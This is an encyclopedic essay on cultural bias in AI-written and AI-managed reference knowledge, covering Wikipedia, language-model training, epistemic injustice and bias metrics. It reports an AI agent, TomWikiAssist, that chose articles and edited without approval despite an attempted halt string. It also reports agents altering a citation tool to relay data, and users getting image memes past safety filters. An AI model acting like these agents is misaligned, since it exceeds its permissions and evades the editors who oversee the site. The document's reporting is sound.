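# Cultural bias in knowledge that AI systems write and manage

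## How AI systems came to write and manage reference knowledge

Cultural bias in AI-managed knowledge is a systematic tilt in what AI systems write, store or deliver as fact. They treat the facts, values and categories of some groups as everyone's, and misrepresent or leave out other groups. This bias can occur in any knowledge system, meaning anything that stores, organizes or delivers knowledge to the public, such as encyclopedias, search engines, library catalogues, databases and chatbots. Much of the AI in these systems now consists of language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write and answer questions. People wrote most of that text, and some cultures published far more than others. Writers described many groups without asking them, and states, companies and campaigners planted material to persuade readers.

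Some critics argue that AI entrenches these patterns and spreads them further. Many engineers treat the bias as a fault they can measure and repair. Others see a benefit, because a system that has learned human prejudice makes it visible, and people can then correct it. A fourth group blames the developers, arguing that they add the main bias when they tune their models.

### From bots to language models

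Programs were writing encyclopedia articles twenty years before ChatGPT. Wikipedia has allowed bots, programs that make repetitive edits, since 2002, and its rules require the editing community to approve each one. An early bot, rambot, turned census data into short articles about towns in the United States. The linguist Sverker Johansson later built Lsjbot, which creates articles in Swedish and in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the Cebuano Wikipedia now has more articles than any other edition except the English one, despite having relatively few active users. Approved bots made nearly 40% of all Wikipedia edits in 2024, for tasks such as updating statistics, fixing links and reversing vandalism.

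These older bots mostly filled templates with data from tables. The choice of table still introduced bias, since an American census covers only American towns.

Language models took over work that had needed a human writer. They answer factual questions, often in place of a page the reader would once have opened. They also write articles. Researchers at Princeton University estimated in October 2024 that AI had helped create about 5% of some 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from that August, and xAI's Grokipedia is an encyclopedia of AI-written entries. Language models also translate articles between language editions.

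AI systems also work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts stored as links between things ("Lagos", "is in", "Nigeria"). Developers use language models to extract these links from text and to make graphs easier for other AI systems to search. The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025) describes a project to make Wikidata, the free knowledge graph run alongside Wikipedia, easier to search. A team in Berlin spent a year using a language model to convert 30 million Wikidata entries into vectors, which are lists of numbers that capture an entry's meaning and context.

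Dictionary-makers also use language models. *Introducing Human-Centeredness in AI-Assisted Lexicography* (San Martín and Trekker, 2026) describes a workflow in which a lexicographer sets the audience and perspective, supplies example texts, has the model draft a definition, and then corrects the draft. Newer tools automate more of the process. An AI agent is a language model that takes steps by itself, such as searching, editing pages or updating records, and a person may see only the result.

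### How a language model gets its knowledge

A model's knowledge reaches it in stages, and a skew can enter at each of them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and trains the model to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right word becomes a little more likely next time. The model learns facts from the text rather than having them entered one by one. It learns that Paris is the capital of France because sentences that imply it appear often, and its knowledge of facts that few people wrote down is less reliable.

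The mix of text a model is trained on matters a great deal. Companies do not fully disclose it, but San Martín and Trekker report that the largest component in the major commercial models is widely believed to be Common Crawl, a mostly uncurated copy of web pages, over 40% of which are in English. They also describe a second mechanism, called amplification, which makes a model's output more skewed than its training text. If seven in ten texts about weddings put the bride in white, a program that always picks the most likely continuation will put her in white every time. Real systems usually choose among the likely words with some randomness, which reduces the effect by an amount that depends on the settings.

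After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developer shows it example answers and then has people, or other models, rate its attempts, so that it learns which responses to favour. This stage determines the model's tone, what it refuses to answer and which claims it hedges. Developers use it to suppress slurs and stereotypes, though San Martín and Trekker regard prejudice against social groups as an unsolved problem despite these efforts. Post-training can also add cultural bias, because the raters and the people who write their instructions are influenced by their own cultures, and their idea of a sensible answer becomes the default for users everywhere.

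Retrieval happens later, when a user asks a question. The system runs a search and gives the model text from the pages or passages it finds, along with the question. The model then writes an answer that draws on both this text and its training. Retrieval lets a model handle events after its training ended and gives readers sources to check. But the answer now depends on the language of the search, how the search engine ranks pages, and who has published anything. Anyone who can get a page ranked highly can get their words into the answer. San Martín and Trekker prefer retrieval from collections that lexicographers have chosen themselves, since an open web search may return unreliable pages or pages that another AI wrote.

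The stages also form a loop. AI-written text goes onto the web, later training collections include it, and the next generation of models learns the distortions of the previous one.

Developers train AI systems on Wikipedia, and Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) lists it among the sources that AI answers cite most often. An imbalance in Wikipedia can therefore reach people who never visit the site.

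### Dominance, discrimination and manipulation

Three patterns in the human record need separate names, because they have different causes and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

Dominance means that one culture's facts, values or categories are treated as the default for everyone, which can happen without anyone intending it. Readers have opened Wikipedia articles about 1.9 trillion times in the past decade, and Seets and colleagues found that 49% of those views went to the English edition. Hindi is the third most-spoken language in the world, but its edition ranks 25th in views. Mandarin Chinese, the second most-spoken, ranks eighth, though mainland China has blocked Wikipedia since April 2019, which must explain part of the gap. Many Hindi speakers probably look things up in English, and so read what English-language editors thought worth writing.

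Discrimination is worse or stereotyped treatment of people because of the group they belong to. Francesca Tripodi, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, studied which Wikipedia biographies editors propose for deletion. Fortune covered her work in *Women's Wikipedia pages are more likely than men's to be nominated* (2021). In April 2017 women were the subjects of 17% of published biographies but 41% of those nominated for deletion. New articles probably attract more nominations than old ones, so if women made up a larger share of the new biographies, some of the gap would reflect the age of the pages rather than discrimination. Age probably does not explain all of so large a gap.

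Manipulation occurs when a state, company or group deliberately shapes the record so that readers believe what suits it. Russia has a fork of Wikipedia, a copy that its operators edit separately and that the original's volunteers cannot change. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia editors, covered research on knowledge manipulation in that fork. Smaller operators do similar things on Wikipedia itself, where the Princeton researchers found that some AI-assisted articles in their sample promoted businesses or political interests.

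The patterns can overlap in a single article, but they call for different responses. For example, more writing from neglected regions would reduce dominance without stopping a government from editing its own copy.

### Kinds of bias and kinds of harm

Computer scientists had a vocabulary for this before language models existed. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. By this definition, a random error is not a bias, and neither is a consistent distinction made for a fair reason. They then sorted biases by origin.

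- **Preexisting bias** comes from society, or from the designer's own attitudes, and is there before anyone builds the system.
- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the tool. Friedman and Nissenbaum gave the case of airline booking systems: a small screen shows only a few flights at a time, so the rule that ranks flights can hand business to one airline.
- **Emergent bias** appears only in use, when the users, their values or the state of knowledge differ from what the designer assumed. One of their examples is mathematics software built as a competitive game and then given to pupils whose culture prizes cooperation.

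Preexisting, technical and emergent bias all occur in language models. Training data that is mostly in English carries preexisting bias, and a model's preference for the likeliest wording is a technical bias. Emergent bias arises when a developer tunes a model to the taste of American raters and people in Jakarta then use it. It also arises when AI text returns as training data. Knowing the origin of a bias helps an engineer decide where to look, but several origins can produce the same wrong answer, and testing the answer alone will not show which one is responsible.

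San Martín and Trekker make a different distinction, between biases that evidence can settle and those it cannot settle alone. If a model gives a word's nineteenth-century sense as the current one, or applies English usage in a Spanish entry, a lexicographer can check the claim against a collection of real texts. Cultural bias, prejudice against social groups, and what they call epistemic bias (favouring the mainstream concepts of richer countries over other traditions of knowledge) raise questions of visibility and legitimacy. Someone has to decide which perspectives an entry should include, because counting existing texts only reproduces their imbalance. They conclude that a dictionary cannot be fully neutral and should aim for fairness and a suitable range of perspectives.

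There are also two kinds of harm. Some harms deny a particular person a good, as when a hiring program rejects a qualified applicant or a bank's model turns down a loan application. Representational harms lie in how a group is portrayed or left out, as when an encyclopedia omits the group's scientists or a chatbot describes its customs as oddities. Reference works mostly cause representational harm, which is harder to measure because it is spread thinly over many readers and often no single person can show a loss. It may still lead to people being denied jobs or loans later, if employers and lenders have learned from such works what a scientist or a reliable borrower looks like.

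### The skew that was already there

Wikipedia is the best place to see what AI inherited, since its records are public. As of 2024, 80% of its active editors were men and 14% were women, although women are close to half of its readers. Editors choose their own topics, so this imbalance affects what gets written. Women in Red, a volunteer Wikipedia project to add biographies of women, reported that 20.38% of the English edition's 2,135,812 biographies were about women on 20 June 2026, up a little over three percentage points since April 2017.

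Wikipedia would have more biographies of men than of women even if it summarised its sources faithfully, because past societies barred women from most of the offices and professions that make a person notable, and the newspapers and histories that editors must cite have their own biases. Comparisons within a single profession are a better guide to Wikipedia's own bias. PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* summarises earlier analyses of sociology, economics and physics, which found that male academics were roughly twice as likely as female academics to have a biography, and that women often needed many more publications to get one. In biology, as the article's title indicates, the gap has since reversed.

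Wikipedia also draws complaints about language and politics. About 45% of its more than 600,000 active users contribute to the English edition. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger and a number of Republican lawmakers accuse the site of a left-wing, academic slant. In November 2025, the other co-founder, Jimmy Wales, said that the article titled "Gaza genocide" fell short of the site's neutrality standards. Editors who had spent a great deal of time weighing the sources told him to argue his case like anybody else. Wilmot argues that such disputes have grown sharper because chatbots now repeat Wikipedia's content.

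### Wikipedia's rules on AI text and agents

English Wikipedia went from warily tolerating AI to prohibiting it in about three years. In 2023 its editors thought a ban would be too harsh because some of them found AI helpful. By August 2025 reviewers were complaining about a flood of drafts with invented references, and the community adopted a policy that let users nominate suspected AI-generated articles for speedy deletion, without the usual week of discussion.

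On 20 March 2026 the editors went further and prohibited "the use of LLMs [large language models] to generate or rewrite article content", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous guideline had only barred using them to write new articles from scratch (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). Editors may still use a model to copyedit their own writing, if they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use one to help translate articles into English, if they know the source language well enough to check the result. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* reports that the vote was 40 to 2, and that the guideline warns reviewers not to act on writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a chatbot.

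The rule's stated reason is that AI text often violates the site's core content policies. Those policies require a neutral point of view, verifiable sources and no original research, but the complaints that led to the ban were mostly about fabrication and workload. Cultural bias was at most a secondary motive. The rule should reduce the amount of AI text that later AI systems take from this site, but it doesn't correct the existing skew from human editors. It also applies only to the English edition. Other language communities set their own policies, and small editions have fewer people to check what a model writes.

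In early March, just before the vote, editors identified an account called TomWikiAssist as an AI agent and blocked it indefinitely for running unapproved bot scripts, an offence under the older bot rules. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) names its operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. Jacobs had set the agent to work because important material seemed to be missing from Wikipedia. According to the agent's blog, it then chose the articles itself and made changes without human approval. One editor tried and failed to stop it with a string of text meant to halt any agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Jacobs conceded that they "might have suggested" the topic of the agent's widely noticed blog posts complaining about its treatment, so the posts are poor evidence that the agent had a grievance. The editing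 matters more here, because a program was deciding what an encyclopedia lacked, and the volunteers learned of it only afterwards.

In June 2026, Wales told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly (TechCentral.ie, 2026). He said that newer models invented facts less, but that the problem was still "very, very bad". He did see a use for agents in alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. People would still write the text, but software would have some influence on what they notice.

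Rules of this kind depend on knowing who is editing. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, announced that it had found unapproved edits on its wikis by agents it believes OpenAI operated. According to the statement, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), general readers could not see the edited pages, and almost all the edits were tests. A few were more troubling because they altered the settings of a citation tool, apparently to use it as a relay for fetching data from other sites, as Greig reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026). The agents also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

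None of this slanted an article, and the foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data. It worries that agents could make large numbers of misleading edits, which volunteers would then have to find and undo. It wants AI companies to run agents that a site's owners can easily identify, so the owners can decide how to deal with them.

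## The view that AI entrenches the knowledge of dominant groups

The most pessimistic of the four views is that AI systems take the knowledge of groups that already have power and present it to everyone else as plain fact. This view is older than chatbots. Its proponents come mainly from philosophy, information studies, computer science and the study of race and empire, and several have worked inside the industry, at Google's AI laboratories.

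### Search engines, empire and web text

The American scholar Safiya Noble (2018), in *Algorithms of Oppression*, describes a search she made in 2011 as a doctoral student. She wanted ideas for entertaining her preteen stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, so she typed "black girls" into Google. The first page was full of pornography. Her past browsing included many Black feminist texts, and she had expected this to change the results, but it made no difference.

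Noble argues that a search engine does more than mirror its users. In 2013 a United Nations advertising campaign printed Google's autocomplete suggestions over the mouths of women ("women should" led to "stay at home" and "be slaves") to show how much sexism remained. She accepts that the suggestions reflected sexism but objects that the campaign blamed only the people typing. Clicks, paid advertising and Google's own business interests all influenced which results ranked highest. A minority could therefore be outnumbered and outspent in determining the results about itself, and readers took those results for neutral information. Bad portrayals do more harm to marginalized groups than to powerful ones, because strangers are more likely to judge a member of a marginalized group by what they have read about the group. As a precedent, she cites scholars' long-standing criticism of the Library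 of Congress subject headings and the Dewey Decimal System for demeaning women, Black people, Jews and Roma.

Her evidence covers 2009 to 2015, and she expected it to be out of date by the time anyone read it. Google's ranking method is also secret, so her searches cannot show how much clicks and advertising each contributed to a result.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, place such cases in the longer history of coloniality, meaning the patterns of power that outlived colonial rule, including power over what counts as knowledge. They argue that a few rich states, and now technology companies, set standards that people elsewhere have to live with. This can happen without anyone intending it, because engineers inherit institutions and categories and seldom ask where they came from. For example, a review of AI ethics guidelines found that Africa, South and Central America and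 Central Asia had little part in the debate. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain.

Most of the cases Mohamed and colleagues discuss concern labour, policing and policy, so the cases support a claim about reference knowledge only by analogy. They also warn against dividing the world too neatly into West and rest, or powerful and oppressed. The warning applies to encyclopedias too, since a national elite can dominate a poor country's written record as thoroughly as foreigners can.

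Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They followed text from the writer to the training set and found that the range of voices narrowed at every step, so even a collection as large as the web can leave out some people's views.

The narrowing of training data starts with internet access, which is more common among younger people and in richer countries. The data then draws more on some sites than others. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Harassment also drives some writers away. In several documented cases, Twitter suspended people who had received death threats and left the senders' accounts open. Writers who move to small blogs are harder for web crawlers to find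 because few pages link to them. Bender and colleagues give the example of older people who blog about age discrimination.

Developers then filter the pages the crawler collects. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to keep pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and the Reddit-linked pages, and nobody measured what it discarded. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, another widely used collection, excluded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual. This rule probably removed a lot of pornography and some hate speech, but it must also have removed pages on which gay men use some of those words about themselves.

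All this is good evidence that web text over-represents certain writers, but weaker evidence about viewpoints. Young American men hold a range of views, and Bender and colleagues mostly infer viewpoints from who is writing. They say that white supremacist and misogynist views are more common in English training data than in the American and British populations. That may well be right, but it depends largely on this inference.

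They also warned of "value-lock", in which a model preserves older ways of describing the world after society has moved on. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia editors wrote or updated articles about earlier police shootings. A model trained before then would have missed the change, and in 2021 it seemed unlikely that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up. Developers now release new models every few months and connect them to web search, so this is less of a concern. It still applies to movements that the media ignored, because neither retraining nor search can recover information that nobody recorded.

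### Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice

These critics think a skewed record is inaccurate and also wrongs people. To explain why, many draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker. The idea of a distinct wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers comes from her 2007 book, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*.

One kind, which Fricker calls testimonial injustice, occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Her chapter *Testimonial Injustice* uses an example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Tom Ripley over the disappearance of the man she was going to marry. The man's father dismisses her by contrasting "female intuition" with facts.

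*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) adds a real case from Flint, Michigan, where the city council decided in 2013 to take the city's water from a polluted river. Residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage, but officials kept dismissing them until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead.

Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an important experience, or cannot get others to understand it, because the concepts their society shares don't cover it. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who worked at an American university in the 1970s and left her job after a professor repeatedly molested her. When an official asked why she had left, she had no accepted term for what had happened. One of the women planning a public meeting about such behaviour suggested calling it "sexual harassment".

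Marge can explain what she means, but the man she tells does not believe her. Wood might have struggled to explain her experience even to a sympathetic official. An AI system could fail people in either way, by repeating accounts that discredit them or by lacking the concepts they think with.

Kay and colleagues acknowledge that Black feminist scholars such as Patricia Hill Collins explored similar ideas before Fricker, and that critics fault Fricker for giving these scholars too little credit. If the critics are right, this lack of credit is an example of the epistemic injustice that Fricker's theory describes.

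### Four forms in generative AI, and a proposed fifth

Kay and colleagues distinguish four forms of epistemic injustice in AI systems that generate text or images. All their cases involve models from 2023 or earlier.

*Amplified testimonial injustice* occurs when a model repeats at scale the prejudice or propaganda in its training data. In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ChatGPT to write up 100 false narratives. The model, GPT-3.5, wrote 80 of them, and two months later its successor GPT-4 wrote all 100. One output presented China's internment camps for Uyghurs as vocational training centres. Another repeated the lie that families bereaved by the Parkland school shooting were "crisis actors". The test showed that the models had absorbed these stories and would write them on request. Because the testers asked for falsehoods, the test gives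 little evidence of what a user with an honest question would have read, and Kay and colleagues themselves call it a simulation.

In *manipulative testimonial injustice*, a person deliberately uses the model to discredit others. Users of the message board 4chan circulated instructions for getting white supremacist memes past the safety filters of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, and the investigative group Bellingcat replicated the technique. Because such tools exist, people can also deny real evidence more easily. A candidate for Congress in Missouri claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake.

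*Generative hermeneutical ignorance* is a model's lack of cultural understanding. In 2023 a blogger discussed a slideshow of imagined group selfies from the past, made with the image generator Midjourney. Japanese warriors, Native Americans, and Aztecs standing beside Spanish conquistadors all had the same broad American grin. This is only one slideshow, but it illustrates the view better than the NewsGuard test because the distortion appeared when nobody was trying to provoke a falsehood.

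*Hermeneutical access injustice* means that people get worse or different information because of who they are or what language they speak. Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5 about airstrikes in several languages. For a Turkish strike on alleged Kurdish militants, it gave lower average death tolls in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli strikes, it gave lower figures in Hebrew than in Arabic, and in one case it was more likely to deny in Hebrew that the strike had happened. Someone who asked in only one language could not have noticed these differences.

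In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) proposes another form of epistemic injustice, "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which models gradually displace concepts that do not fit the dominant frame. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared some of our certainties to hinges because they must stay fixed for us to question or doubt other things. A community that loses such a concept therefore also loses the thinking that depended on it.

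His main example comes from the Akan people of West Africa. On 7 July 2025 he asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, what drives a person, why humans are social beings and how fatherhood shapes children. Akan thought has a concept for each question:

- *okra*, that which gives life to the body
- *sunsum*, the activating principle in a person
- *mogya*, blood as the social nature of a human being
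- *ntoro*, the spiritual inheritance a father passes to his children

ChatGPT mentioned none of them, though Mollema grants that it can define such words if asked. He objects that it gives everybody a default answer drawn from Western biology, Christianity and popular culture, and presents this as a "view from nowhere", without indicating that it belongs to a particular culture. He does not want it to answer in Akan terms by default either.

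Four English questions asked on one day are thin evidence, and the answers unsurprisingly left out Akan concepts. The claim of erasure is also about what people will stop thinking over a period of years, and the test shows only what one model left out. His other case is the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refused to tell reporters who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is. That looks like censorship, because a great deal of text discusses him and rarity in the training data therefore cannot explain the refusal.

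### The argument from lost sources

These writers differ in emphasis, but their arguments fit together as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Unequal power shapes the written record, because some groups publish more and get more links, readers and protection.
2. Language models learn from that record and favour what is common in it.
3. Their answers lose their sources and look neutral.
4. People write new text from those answers, and developers train later models on it.

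Therefore, unless someone intervenes, AI systems entrench the knowledge of the groups that dominated the record to begin with.

The claim about unequal power has good support from Bender and colleagues and from Wikipedia's records of its own editors. Other researchers have measured whose culture the models favour and run experiments on how people and AI systems influence each other. The loss of sources needs a separate argument because it is the clearest difference between an AI answer and the page of links it replaced.

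*Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures* (Ozturkcan, 2026) discusses "zero-click AI", systems that compose an answer on a platform's own page, with no prominent sources and no need to go anywhere else. In one example, a student looking up a health condition reads a short summary with no visible author, instead of seeing a list of articles by doctors and medical associations as she once would have. Links to those articles let readers trace a claim and brought visitors, income and reputation to whoever had done the work. Without the links, the platform gets the credibility that belonged to the doctors.

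Missing sources matter for cultural bias because readers use an account's source to correct for its point of view. Someone who sees that an account of a Kenyan land dispute comes from a London newspaper can allow for the newspaper's perspective. If the source is missing, readers get the London account as the answer and don't know whose perspective it reflects.

Ozturkcan claims only that this harm arises reliably when three conditions hold together: the answer shows no prominent sources, it takes readers' attention away from the original authors, and the platform's rules on ranking and revenue leave those authors unpaid and unable to object. The argument is conceptual, and Ozturkcan gives no figures for how often all three hold. Many AI systems now show links, and a system that displays them prominently does not meet the first condition. Ozturkcan would require at least three links per answer,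 each with author, outlet and year, along with public audits of the sources' languages and regions. The audits probably matter more for cultural bias, since links to three American newspapers would satisfy the first requirement.

The four premises also omit a comparison with what people would otherwise have read. An AI answer entrenches dominance only if it is at least as skewed as that alternative. For many people the alternative is English Wikipedia or a page of search results, both of which have serious biases. A current chatbot would probably suggest much better activities for Black girls than Google did in 2011. The critics therefore need to show that AI does worse than these alternatives, or that it reaches people who used to learn from more local sources.

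### Objections and replies

One objection is that a claim can be common in a collection of text without helping one group dominate another. For example, most pages about the composition of water state that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and a model does not oppress anyone by repeating this.

Miragoli (2024) argues in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice* that the fault in AI systems is "epistemic conformism", a tendency to treat information as relevant only if, and only because, it is statistically dominant. Such a system serves people with common questions well and people with unusual ones badly. In an invented example, a girl called Irina has begun to have feelings for other girls and searches Google to understand these feelings, but finds mostly heterosexual perspectives and sexualized material. Miragoli calls this "zetetic injustice", an unjust obstacle to someone's inquiry.

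This reply works when a perspective is rare because its holders could not publish or because a filter deleted their pages, but not when people examined the view and gave it up. Counting texts cannot distinguish these cases, so the critics have to supply the history of each perspective. The word "only" is also too strong for current language models, which can explain *ntoro* even though few pages discuss it. Frequency seems to have more influence on which concepts a model brings up unasked.

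Mollema considers a related objection, that dominant and marginalized groups share much of their everyday knowledge, such as taking an umbrella when it looks like rain. He agrees, but answers that this shared knowledge is safe because it is everywhere in the training data, and that the knowledge at risk is what only one culture has.

A more serious problem is that almost any result seems to fit the theory. Leaving out Akan concepts counts as erasure, while using them clumsily counts as ignorance. Mollema expects AI to make groups' concepts more alike, but in the airstrike experiment the answers differed between languages, and Kay and colleagues count that as an injustice too. Both complaints may be fair, but if the theory allows for both uniform and divergent answers, its proponents need to explain when to expect each.

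Some people who hold this view make claims that could turn out false. Ozturkcan names conditions under which the harm should not occur. Kay and colleagues outline a test in which researchers ask members of a group which stories discredit them and write prompts based on those stories. Members then judge how often a model's answers repeat the stories, and the rate could turn out to be low. Kay and colleagues do not settle who should speak for a group whose members disagree.

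The remaining objection is that AI widens access to knowledge. A Hindi speaker can now ask a chatbot about a subject that no Hindi encyclopedia covers and get an answer in Hindi. Kay and colleagues agree that AI could do this kind of good, and suggest that it could help people who are cut off from others like them find words for their experience. A chatbot in the 1970s could not have taken the term "sexual harassment" from texts that did not yet contain it, but a woman who has never heard the term could learn it from a chatbot today.

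Other critics reply that people could have the benefits without the harms. Language models have improved automatic captions for deaf people, but Bender and colleagues argue that larger models are not the only way to improve them further. If larger models prove essential, they add, developers could keep them for captioning and limit other uses. Ozturkcan accepts that short answers help people who read poorly or need health information quickly. That may justify moving the sources into an expandable list, but not removing them.

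These replies are persuasive about design, but they do not show that the systems people use now do more harm than good. Harm and benefit can also occur together, since the Hindi speaker may learn something true in categories taken from English sources.

Researchers could test this view by following two similar groups of people for several years, one relying on AI answers and the other on search engines and encyclopedias, and recording the concepts and sources that appear in their writing. If the view is right, the AI users should lose more local concepts and draw on a narrower range of sources than the other group. If they kept as many local concepts as the other group, or gained some, the view would be wrong for those people, even if the training data was skewed.

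A quicker check would be to ask successive models Mollema's questions, in English and in the Akan language Twi, and count how often Akan concepts appear. A steady rise would be evidence against erasure by default, unless developers had deliberately caused it. If they had, the critics would have been right about the bias but too pessimistic about repairing it.

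## The view that bias is a fault to be measured and repaired

Many computer scientists would start by measuring bias, for example by counting how often a model mentions Akan concepts. They treat bias like any other fault in software, so they define a score, find out which systems do badly on it, change something and measure again. The advantage is that other people can check the result, because anyone who claims that a model is fairer or biased has to show a score that supports the claim.

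Every score needs a target, however, and people who agree that a system is biased may have different targets in mind.

### What an unbiased answer would match

An unbiased answer could match the written record, the world as it is, or a standard of equal treatment. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) discusses an image search for "CEO", which illustrates how these targets conflict. Suppose, with invented figures, that women appear in 10% of the photographs of chief executives on the web and hold 20% of the posts. A page of 20 pictures would show two women if it matched the record, four if it matched the world, and ten if it gave women and men equal space.

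The record is the easiest target, because a program trained on it will roughly match it without further work. But the record mostly reflects what photographers and editors chose to publish. Singh and Joachims point out that people may treat a page of results as a sample of reality, and cite evidence that skewed image results change what people believe about an occupation. This is a good reason to make results match the world rather than the record.

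Matching the world is often impossible because nobody has the figures for most encyclopedic questions. Governments count managers, but nobody has counted the people who deserved a biography in 1850. The world also reflects past exclusion. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022) gives the example of a knowledge graph that accurately lists every president of the United States as a man. A program that used it to predict who could become president would wrongly rule out women, whom the law does not exclude. Kraft and Usbeck would therefore like predictions to rest on the world as it should be. But people disagree about how it should be, and a reader who wants to know how many chief executives are women needs the real figure.

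Equal treatment has more than one meaning. Suppose a program guesses the occupations of people in a database. Demographic parity requires it to be equally likely to guess "surgeon" for a woman and for a man. Predictive parity requires its guesses of "surgeon" to be right equally often for women and men. If most surgeons in the database are men, a program could satisfy predictive parity and still guess "surgeon" far more often for men.

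Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, suggests that whether a model's answers should vary depends on the question. "Who is the CEO of Microsoft?" has one correct answer, so any variation means some answers are wrong. A request to describe a chief executive has no single correct answer, and a model that always describes the same sort of man leaves everyone else out. Dhingra argues that developers who tune a model for one aim can make it worse at another. The distinction between the two kinds of question works for simple cases, but many reference questions involve both. An article on the great scientists of the twentieth century has to get its facts right, and someone also has to choose whom to include.

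### Measuring associations between words

The best-known measure of bias in text uses word embeddings. These are tables that assign each word a vector, with similar vectors for words used in similar contexts. One can picture each vector as an arrow and compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

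In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) turned this into a test by adapting the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one idea with another. *Science* published the final version of the paper in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

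The test needs two sets of target words, such as men's names (X) and women's names (Y), and two sets of attribute words, such as career words (A) and family words (B). For each name *w*, the researcher calculates how much closer it is to the career words than to the family words:

*s*(*w*) = average cosine of *w* with the words in A − average cosine of *w* with the words in B

The effect size *d* then compares the two sets of names:

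*d* = (average *s* over X − average *s* over Y) ÷ standard deviation of *s* over all the names

Here is a small example with invented cosines.

| Name | Average cosine with career words | Average cosine with family words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Paul | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Amy | 0.21 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Joan | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.01 |

The men's names average 0.04 and the women's −0.04, a difference of 0.08. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.05, so *d* is 0.08 ÷ 0.05 = 1.6. The largest possible *d* is 2.

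An effect size as large as 1.6 means that the two sets of names separate cleanly, but they may still be close together. If every value of *s* in the table were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.6. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also warn against comparing their numbers with those from the psychological test, because their "subjects" are words and not people.

They applied the test to GloVe, a widely used embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. As a harmless check, they confirmed that flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (*d* = 1.50). European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words (1.41), and men's names were closer than women's to career words (1.81). To show why this matters, they describe a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of the words. It would give a lower rating to a review that named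 Black actors, even if the rest of the review were identical.

Another of their results is harder to classify. They took 50 occupations and measured how strongly the embedding linked each one with women. The links correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in those jobs in the United States. If the target is the world as it is, this is knowledge. If the target is equal treatment, it becomes a bias as soon as a program uses it to sort job applications. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues conclude that prejudice is bias with harmful consequences, and that no algorithm can find it without some understanding of the society concerned. (Embeddings can also serve historians as a record of past attitudes.)

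Researchers also find only the biases they think to test for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an expert in the United States who never thinks of caste, and so misses a bias against certain Indian surnames. It proposes a program that searches an embedding for such patterns and writes the tests itself. This should help with groups that researchers overlook, but only if their names appear in the training text often enough to have reliable vectors.

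### Sharing attention in a ranked list

A knowledge system can treat a group unfairly even when it has no false or missing statements. Suppose someone searches an encyclopedia for chemists and gets ten equally relevant biographies, eight of men and two of women, with the women at ranks 9 and 10. Readers pay most attention to the top of a list. A common estimate of the attention at each rank is 1/log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1 for the first rank, 0.5 for the third, 0.30 for the ninth and 0.29 for the tenth.

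The weights of the ten ranks add up to 4.54, of which the two women's biographies account for 0.59. These biographies are 20% of the articles but get 13% of the attention. On average, a woman's biography gets about 40% less attention than a man's, although a reader has no reason to prefer either.

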